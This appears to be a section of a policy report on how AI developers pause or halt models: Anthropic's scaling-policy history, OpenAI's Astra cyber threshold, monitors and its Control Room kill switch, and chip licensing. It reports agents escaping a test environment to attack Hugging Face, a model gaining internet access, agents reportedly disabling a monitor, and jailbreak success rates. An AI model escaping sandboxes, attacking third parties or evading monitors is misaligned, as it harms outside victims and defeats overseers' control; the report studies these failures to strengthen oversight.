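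His criteria rule out most worries about AI. To meet them, an ability has to create a plausible new danger to society, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. It also has to be something models might gain fairly soon. The safeguards against it have to be difficult to adopt, because a company can adopt easy ones without waiting for a threshold. And the ability has to be described precisely enough to guide test design.

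Karnofsky lists six AI abilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern cyberattacks. The other two are dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion and automating AI research.

Early company thresholds were vague. OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Karnofsky therefore pairs each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run within a year or so. For cyberattacks, experts like those in a mid-sized state programme would use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on consenting organisations. If the model passes, no practical test could show that it lacks the ability, so the company should assume it may well have it. Cheaper tests are still useful if failing them is good evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval.

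Karnofsky presents all this as a sketch, without firm conclusions. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

The automation of AI research is probably the hardest of the six to define. Karnofsky's threshold is an AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that speeds up progress dramatically compared with 2022–2024. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose two thresholds that came out of a workshop with 20 participants:

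- AI agents automate most internal research when a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.
- AI agents can dramatically accelerate dangerous progress when they could reach catastrophic abilities quickly (within about a year), using less than 100 times the training compute of a leading developer and the help of only a handful of people with generic technical skills.

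Testing directly whether a company has crossed the first threshold would mean laying off half its researchers, which no company will do. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching indirect signs instead, such as how much code the agents write, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and add that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare.

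That preparation time matters for any threshold. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 129 days, or between five and six times in two years. A company that needs two years to build its safeguards would therefore have to start when its models can handle tasks only about a fiftieth as long as those at the threshold. If it waits until a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, it faces a two-year pause.

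### Anthropic's first test schedule

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic committed to pausing training before a model's abilities exceeded the security measures for its level.

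Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in training methods, so better methods count as additional compute.

Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. Because the margin was larger than the interval between tests, a model could not cross it undetected if its abilities grew in line with effective compute.

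Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the tests trigger at 100. If Anthropic tests at 24 units, then at 96, then at 384, the model passes the first two tests and sets off the third. It is still well below 600. In the worst case, a model just under 100 units passes a test and reaches almost 400 before the next one. It can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous, and this is the time available for completing the evaluation and stopping. The condition is:

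*test interval × growth during evaluation < safety margin*

With a test at every fourfold rise and a sixfold margin, growth during the evaluation has to stay below 1.5 times. If a training run uses a fixed set of computers and takes 60 days to reach 400 units, evaluators have about 30 days before it reaches 600. Testing at every eightfold rise would be too infrequent, since a model that passed at 96 units would not be tested again until 768, which is beyond the sixfold margin. OpenAI's first framework, as summarised in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, required tests at least every twofold rise. With the same sixfold margin, that would have allowed threefold growth during the evaluation.

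### Where the margin fails

The sixfold margin is measured in compute rather than in the ability that makes a model dangerous. If that ability appears abruptly, a model may become dangerous with much less than six times the compute at which a test can first detect the ability.

| After a passed test at 96 units | Ability becomes dangerous at | Next test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability grows with compute | 600 units | 384 units | Pause in time |
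| Ability appears abruptly | 200 units | 384 units | Too late |
| New tools bring out the ability | 96 units, with no more training | Up to three months later | May be too late |

If a capability emerges abruptly, Anthropic's measurements might give no warning. The company proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as a model's average error in predicting text. Like Epoch's index, that error can change smoothly while a single skill improves suddenly.

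Gains from new tools require no additional training compute, so they never trigger a test under the fourfold rule. The three-month rule covers them, but with a delay. Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by defining an ASL-3 model as one that could do dangerous things either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Testers were supposed to use nearly the best available methods for drawing out a model's abilities. This helps with known methods, but testers cannot use tools that do not exist yet.

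Setting a trigger at a sixth of the dangerous compute would also have required Anthropic to know how much compute makes a model dangerous before any dangerous model existed. Anthropic described the sixfold margin as an aim and acknowledged that nobody could place an upper limit on what a model can do.

### What a triggered test set in motion

If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the investigation found that the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better test and update the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.

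Anthropic planned to immediately lock down access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the model had already passed the next level during training. Senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers. It expected the margin would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

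An alarming result would stop training while people deliberated, which is the main purpose of an automatic halt. But a person had to stop the run, and the company itself judged whether the alarm was false.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, loosened the testing schedule. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three-month rule with six months of accumulated improvements, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it considered the science of testing too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Both reasons are plausible, but without a stated margin, nobody can check whether the interval is short enough.

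### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
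|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Tests at every 4× rise in effective compute and every 3 months | Tests at every 4× rise or after 6 months of improvements | Risk report every 3–6 months |
| Safety margin | 6× | Not specified | Not specified |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

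One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gives for the change is that its thresholds proved ambiguous. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, which is another example of the response time problem.

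The other reasons are that governments have moved slowly on safety and that a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that meeting the highest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Another argument in the policy is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report the further justification that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

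Ambiguous test results alone seem a weak reason to give up pausing. When Anthropic was unsure whether its models had reached ASL-3, it applied the safeguards as a precaution and found the burden reasonable. Ambiguity is a much bigger problem when the safeguards don't exist, because an unclear result could then lead to a pause of unknown length.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly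 consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that most worries the company. Even if Anthropic is ahead, its lead may be shorter than the time its safeguards need. If it is four months ahead and the safeguards will take six months, it can stop delaying at least two months before they are ready.

### A binding promise?

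The earlier pause commitment always had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. Version 2 widened the exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Many people nevertheless took the commitment as binding. Around the time of the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said that if a system showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would not release that system or train more powerful models until safeguards were in place. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was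 binding.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company is basically giving up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, though they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

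Honesty about this has some value, since outsiders could otherwise have relied on a pause mechanism that didn't exist. The change still matters in practice, because Anthropic used to need a special reason to continue without safeguards and now promises to stop only in special circumstances.

Much therefore depends on how the automated research threshold is defined. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly causes a doubling in the rate of progress that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Its estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, but well below it if other companies' models are included. Two reasonable readings of the same data could thus lead to opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic's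 remaining promises apply.

### Who decides at Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are risky anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve the report.

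Outside reviewers have less power and can't stop a training run. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, and the policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from serving as reviewers. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

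### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

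OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing work on one of its models over cyber concerns.

The pause applied to particular activities, so work that met the new requirements could continue. By mid-August some training and testing of Astra had met them, but OpenAI still had to move and upgrade the environments for a significant number of workloads, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

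The threshold explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and a July security incident involving other OpenAI models.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had scored perfectly on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws, where it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

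OpenAI gained 25 days by acting on doubt. If it had waited for proof, work could have continued until September in environments it already considered inadequate. A rule that triggers a halt when a company can't rule out a danger provides a safety margin, even when nobody knows how much compute separates the trigger from the danger. Such a rule also causes more false halts, although the Astra halt was not one of them.

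OpenAI built a Critical model despite the margin, because Astra already had the ability when the evaluations revealed it. OpenAI had some warning, since it had treated its models as High, the level below Critical, since February. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, finding that a model was past the next level would have led the company to lock the weights and discuss whether to delete them. OpenAI instead strengthened its safeguards until it judged them sufficient for release.

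OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for defensive work. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still couldn't rely on refusals alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once, although repeated attempts are not really independent. OpenAI's other defences include classifiers that screen for misuse and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts.

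OpenAI defined the threshold, ran most of the reported tests, approved the safeguards and decided when to restart. No outside body had to agree before work resumed. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Much of the discussion of safety cases for AI concerns release, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, which it defines to include training and fine-tuning.

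The proposal would change what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under a capability threshold, training continues until a test shows danger, or at least until the company can no longer rule it out. Requiring a safety case would instead halt training by default until someone shows that it can safely continue. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results left the company unsure what to do under a capability threshold, but they would count against continuing if a safety case were required.

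A safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can argue that the model will lack a dangerous ability, or that security measures will contain it even if it gains one. The first argument relies on predicting abilities, which is unreliable for individual ones. The second is more robust to a sudden gain, because the developer can assume that the model will become much more capable than expected and consider whether the safeguards would still hold. But this argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and a developer could end up unable to make it.

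The duration of each approval also matters. If one safety case covers an entire training run, the model may change greatly before anyone reviews the argument again. If approval expires after each fourfold rise in effective compute, the developer has to renew the case during the run, which again raises the problem of choosing an interval. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy already recommends that the industry make "strong" safety arguments at its thresholds, preferably with outside parties judging whether they are adequate. With outside review, the people who want to continue would not be the ones granting permission.

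### What a pause costs

A company can keep serving its customers during a pause. In 2023 Anthropic planned to keep its existing models available if it paused, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The main drawback is falling behind rivals. A rival improving by 14 ECI points a year, the recent trend at the frontier, would gain less than one point during a three-week pause like the one that delayed OpenAI's large training run. In six months it would gain 7 points, more than the largest single rise in Epoch's record from GPT-4 to mid-2026.

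Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways for a company to slow down alone. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by spending more time on safety, but only as much time as its lead allows. A company can also drop out of the race, which frees resources for safety research but leaves its rivals' models as dangerous as before.

He disputes the common view that racing is always the rational choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith imagines two countries for which the risk of extinction is 50% if the first builds superintelligent AI alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To see what follows, suppose that the first country values survival at 100 if it leads the resulting world, 60 if its rival leads and 80 if neither dominates. Suppose also that each is equally likely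 to win if both race. The first country's expected values are then:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country races** | 37 | 50 |
| **Country holds back** | 24 | 72 |

The country should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable once each side expects it from the other. Racing alone would beat mutual restraint only if the country valued leading the world at more than 144, since half of 144 and 90% of 80 are both 72.

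Companies face a similar choice. In a stag hunt like this, the conditional promises in Anthropic's policy make sense because they commit the company to caution if others are cautious too. But the promises depend on strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, which competitors may not provide. Carlsmith also warns that a stag hunt can break down if one player has mistaken beliefs. For example, a developer that believes the risk is 5% no matter how fast it goes will race regardless of what others do.

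### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that companies test their models for dangerous abilities and agree to pause together when a model fails. The model's developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would analyse the ability, put safeguards in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

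Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. They could also hire the same auditor to test all their models, with everyone pausing if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least among participants, and would cover rivals that are about to gain the same ability. It wouldn't speed up the first detection, and it would make false alarms more disruptive. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of them stops all five.

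The companies would also have to believe one another's results. A developer that is behind might welcome a pause that holds back the leader, and a leader might avoid running a test that could stop the whole industry. A shared auditor would help with both problems if it could choose the tests and see unreleased models. Some results would still be ambiguous, and Anthropic found that uncertainty about its own models was a weak argument for other companies to act.

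The agreement might be illegal, because competitors that jointly hold back products can violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett treat this as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. A legal duty to pause would reduce that risk, but companies would no longer make the decision, and the government would have to be able to judge the evidence quickly.

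## OpenAI's work on automatic shutdown after July 2026

A company that pauses after a capability test can take weeks to interpret the result, but people may have only minutes or hours to stop a system that is already doing something dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI took more than a week to start stopping them, a rare measurement of human response time at a leading laboratory. OpenAI has since been building a shutdown mechanism that doesn't require a human decision.

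### How long people took

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the cyber skills of several models when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main one responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

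| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A third alert reaches OpenAI |
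| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers |

The attack began early on 11 July, about eight and a half days before the halt began. The third alert came only five and a half hours before the halt. Quicker decisions on 19 July could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack had ended six days earlier.

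The failure went beyond detection, since the tools had worked for both earlier alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but misjudged the danger and let it run. After the second alert, they repaired the flaws they had found but restarted the evaluations too soon, before the leaders in charge of the response understood what the agents had been doing.

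Completing the halt took longer still. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July but initially missed one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its main findings, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. But Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, objects in a letter to OpenAI that these investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their work therefore doesn't cover the response on 19 and 20 July.

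### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. An AI monitor reads this reasoning together with the model's actions and looks for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or attempts to bypass safeguards. When the monitor finds something, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

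Under the new rule, staff stop an evaluation if they are unsure whether it is dangerous, a change from June, when they let the evaluation continue despite their doubts. If staff had applied the rule to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have paused the evaluation by 12:33, five hours earlier than they did. The agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems during those five hours.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a test on past events, and OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. They may do less well on the next incident. Staff would also still have to decide how to respond to a page, and the June alert shows how such a decision can go wrong.

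OpenAI already used these monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. They now cover all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models of Astra's class, they also cover every other internal use with tools. OpenAI therefore decides where to monitor conduct by judging how capable a model is, so a model whose ability is underestimated could run without a monitor.

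OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short time. This default halt would help when staff are absent, but not when they respond and misjudge the problem. The company's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

OpenAI repeated this aim to Congress in a letter that Casar dates to 31 August. A Reuters report on the letter, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, quotes OpenAI as saying its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". OpenAI did not supply the logs lawmakers had requested. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out that the process still relied on people at that point.

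### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any research job's access to a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
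3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor decides that the job should stop, it sends Control Room a termination request. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

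The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that another AI model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop itself. OpenAI thus has the parts of an automatic halt: a monitor, a trigger and an actuator. Under the 30-minute rule, up to an hour can pass between a monitor's finding and a pause. If the monitor gives the order, the delay falls to 35 seconds, plus the time the monitor needs to recognise the problem.

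OpenAI put the control in its inference engines because research jobs are scattered and their code changes often. The engines have far fewer code paths, which makes it easier to check every request. The stop also doesn't rely on a program that an agent may have altered.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a terminated job loses access to model output, but its other processes may continue. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, Control Room stops the agent from planning its next step, but someone has to stop the copying separately.

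Control Room also fails closed, so the engines refuse all requests if the service becomes unavailable. This protects against an attack on the service but causes more false halts. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, research that depends on it would stop for about nine hours a year with no danger present.

Failing closed doesn't help if the monitor stops working, because the monitor then sends no termination requests. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that this kind of safeguard can fail. A sensible addition would be to require a regular signal from each monitor and treat a missing signal as an order to stop.

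It is too early to say how well these measures work. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those halts were false alarms.

### Conduct and ability

OpenAI's monitors look for misconduct, while its thresholds for pausing development depend on capability. The July incident shows why misconduct and capability need separate triggers. It began during a capability test for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full capability. A trigger based only on the final score would have detected nothing while the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

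A model can also behave very differently in different set-ups, even when its ability is the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this type of evaluation. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. A trigger based on ability would treat both set-ups alike, although one is much more dangerous.

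| Situation | Conduct trigger | Ability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A model gains a dangerous skill and doesn't use it | Misses it | Halts, if a test covers the skill |
| A model below the ability threshold breaks its limits | Halts, if the monitor notices | Misses it |
| A person uses a new skill for harm that looks like normal work | Probably misses it | Halts, if a test covers the skill |
| Agents together can do what none can do alone | Halts, if their conduct looks wrong | Misses it, unless tests cover groups |

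The last case is a capability gain that needs no training or new software. OpenAI found that agents pooling their work could do far more than any one of them, so a developer who tests models one at a time may underestimate what a thousand copies can do together.

A conduct trigger can work even after a sudden gain in capability. If a model suddenly becomes able to break into a system, the monitor can still halt it when it tries to do so. But like any tripwire, the monitor has to catch the model before the model can defeat it, so the design still depends on capabilities growing gradually, though to a lesser degree.

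A test of a model's ability could also trigger Control Room. Each agentic job already needs a safety case, which could specify the highest level of ability it assumes. If an automatic test found a higher level, it could send the same termination request that a conduct monitor sends. This would extend the design, since OpenAI describes Control Room as working with its misalignment monitors, which don't measure ability.

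### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory does a million runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor detects 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each took half an hour to check, the laboratory would need 63 people working eight hours a day to check them all.

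Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, so the people reviewing them will probably dismiss some real alerts along with the false ones. If they wrongly clear one real alert in ten, the share of dangerous runs they stop falls from 90% to 81%. OpenAI's evaluations already generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

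A laboratory can reduce the load by requiring stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor will then miss more of the dangerous runs. The figures below are invented but roughly match what a single monitor would produce at three trigger settings.

| Trigger | Dangerous runs detected | False alarms a day | Hours of checking a day | Dangerous runs missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
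| Lenient | 98% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7 |
| Medium | 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 37 |
| Strict | 75% | 100 | 50 | 91 |

Going from the medium setting to the strict one saves 450 hours a day but lets through 54 more dangerous runs a year. The strict setting may be fine if the worst a dangerous run can do is corrupt a test result, but it would be reckless if a run could attack a hospital.

Monitoring would be more likely to catch dangerous behaviour if it came in groups. Casar says about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If its mistakes were independent, a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous runs would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times. But the mistakes may not be independent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that in Anthropic's tests, monitoring caught about half of malicious behaviour, and half of the simulated attacks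 escaped detection in every trial.

Several layers of checking can do better than one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal signals), then a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before people respond. Suppose a second layer forwards 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. The 1,000 false alarms fall to 10, or five hours of work, while detection drops only from 90% to 85.5%. The 99% is probably optimistic, because different AI models will often flag the same harmless runs as suspicious.

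If the laboratory halts every flagged run automatically, it loses a thousand harmless runs a day, or 0.1% of the total, but it can repeat most of them. For short runs, this may well be cheaper than employing 63 people to check the flagged runs.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause a false halt in a long training run. If a monitor checks the run a thousand times, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false halt is 63%. When each halt idles thousands of chips, the developer has a strong reason to loosen the trigger or require a human decision before halting.

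### Graded halts

A developer can respond to an alert without ending the run. It can throttle the system by slowing its actions or limiting its computing power, pause it and keep its state so that work can continue later, or isolate it by removing its access to networks and tools. It can also terminate the system by ending its processes and withdrawing its permissions. A developer may need to isolate a system while deciding whether to terminate it.

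A laboratory can use a more sensitive trigger if the resulting halt is milder. Suppose pausing a run costs $10, terminating it costs $5,000 in lost work, and either would prevent $100,000 of damage if the run were dangerous. If one alert in 1,100 is real, halting a flagged run prevents about $90 of damage on average, which justifies pausing but not terminating. If an investigation during the pause raises the chance of danger to 10%, the expected damage rises to $10,000 and termination is justified. With $100 million of possible damage, the laboratory should terminate on the first alert.

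Throttling is the weakest choice against a capable system, because a slower system can still finish what it started. Its main use is to give reviewers more time. An agent slowed to a tenth of its normal speed can do only three minutes' worth of work during a 30-minute review.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August after several incidents of unsanctioned activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

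According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the NCSC advises that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents. Control Room cuts those links. The article gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment, so someone has to check what is still in progress before restarting anything.

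According to DIGIT, the NCSC also distinguishes between systems in which people approve each action, those in which people watch and can intervene, and those that run without human review. For riskier uses, it recommends both human oversight and technically enforced controls. Under that advice, an automatic halt should supplement the people on call, who could still order a stop if the monitor had not.

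Halts can vary in scope as well as severity. Axios describes a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. A narrow halt limits the disruption from false alarms, but it may leave related agents running. In July, stopping one agent would have achieved little while hundreds of others carried on.

### Pauses and restarts

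OpenAI has also used the broadest kind of halt, stopping whole categories of training. As part of the slowdown that followed the July incident and the evidence about Astra, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said the safety work had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

In September a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI says a monitor caught the incident, and the company paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. According to The Insider, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. If OpenAI's account is right, detection had improved since July, but people still decided to pause the wider programme and restart it.

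The clearest mistake in OpenAI's July response was resuming evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The company has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It now restores work case by case, with network restrictions and closer monitoring. But OpenAI still approves restarts internally, even though every extra day of delay hurts the company.

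Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. Her article appeared on 31 October, a month after training had reportedly resumed, so it is unclear how much of the pause was still in effect. OpenAI now decides both when to halt a system and when to restart it. Under the lawmakers' condition, its monitors could still halt a system within seconds, but an independent body could take as long as it needed to decide whether the system should run again.

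## Chips that stop without renewed permission

OpenAI runs Control Room itself, so nobody outside the company can use it to halt a system or keep one halted. A licence enforced by the chips would give an outside body that power. Each chip would slow down or stop when its permission ran out, and so would any training or use that depended on it.

The idea comes largely from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a smuggled chip that needs regular permission to run would soon stop working. A regulator could use the same mechanism to respond to a dangerous capability gain by refusing to renew permission.

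### From issue to expiry

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a version for existing chips, delivered as an update to their firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware):

1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an amount of use. It signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds.
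2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the amount to its allowance.
4. As the chip works, it subtracts what it uses.
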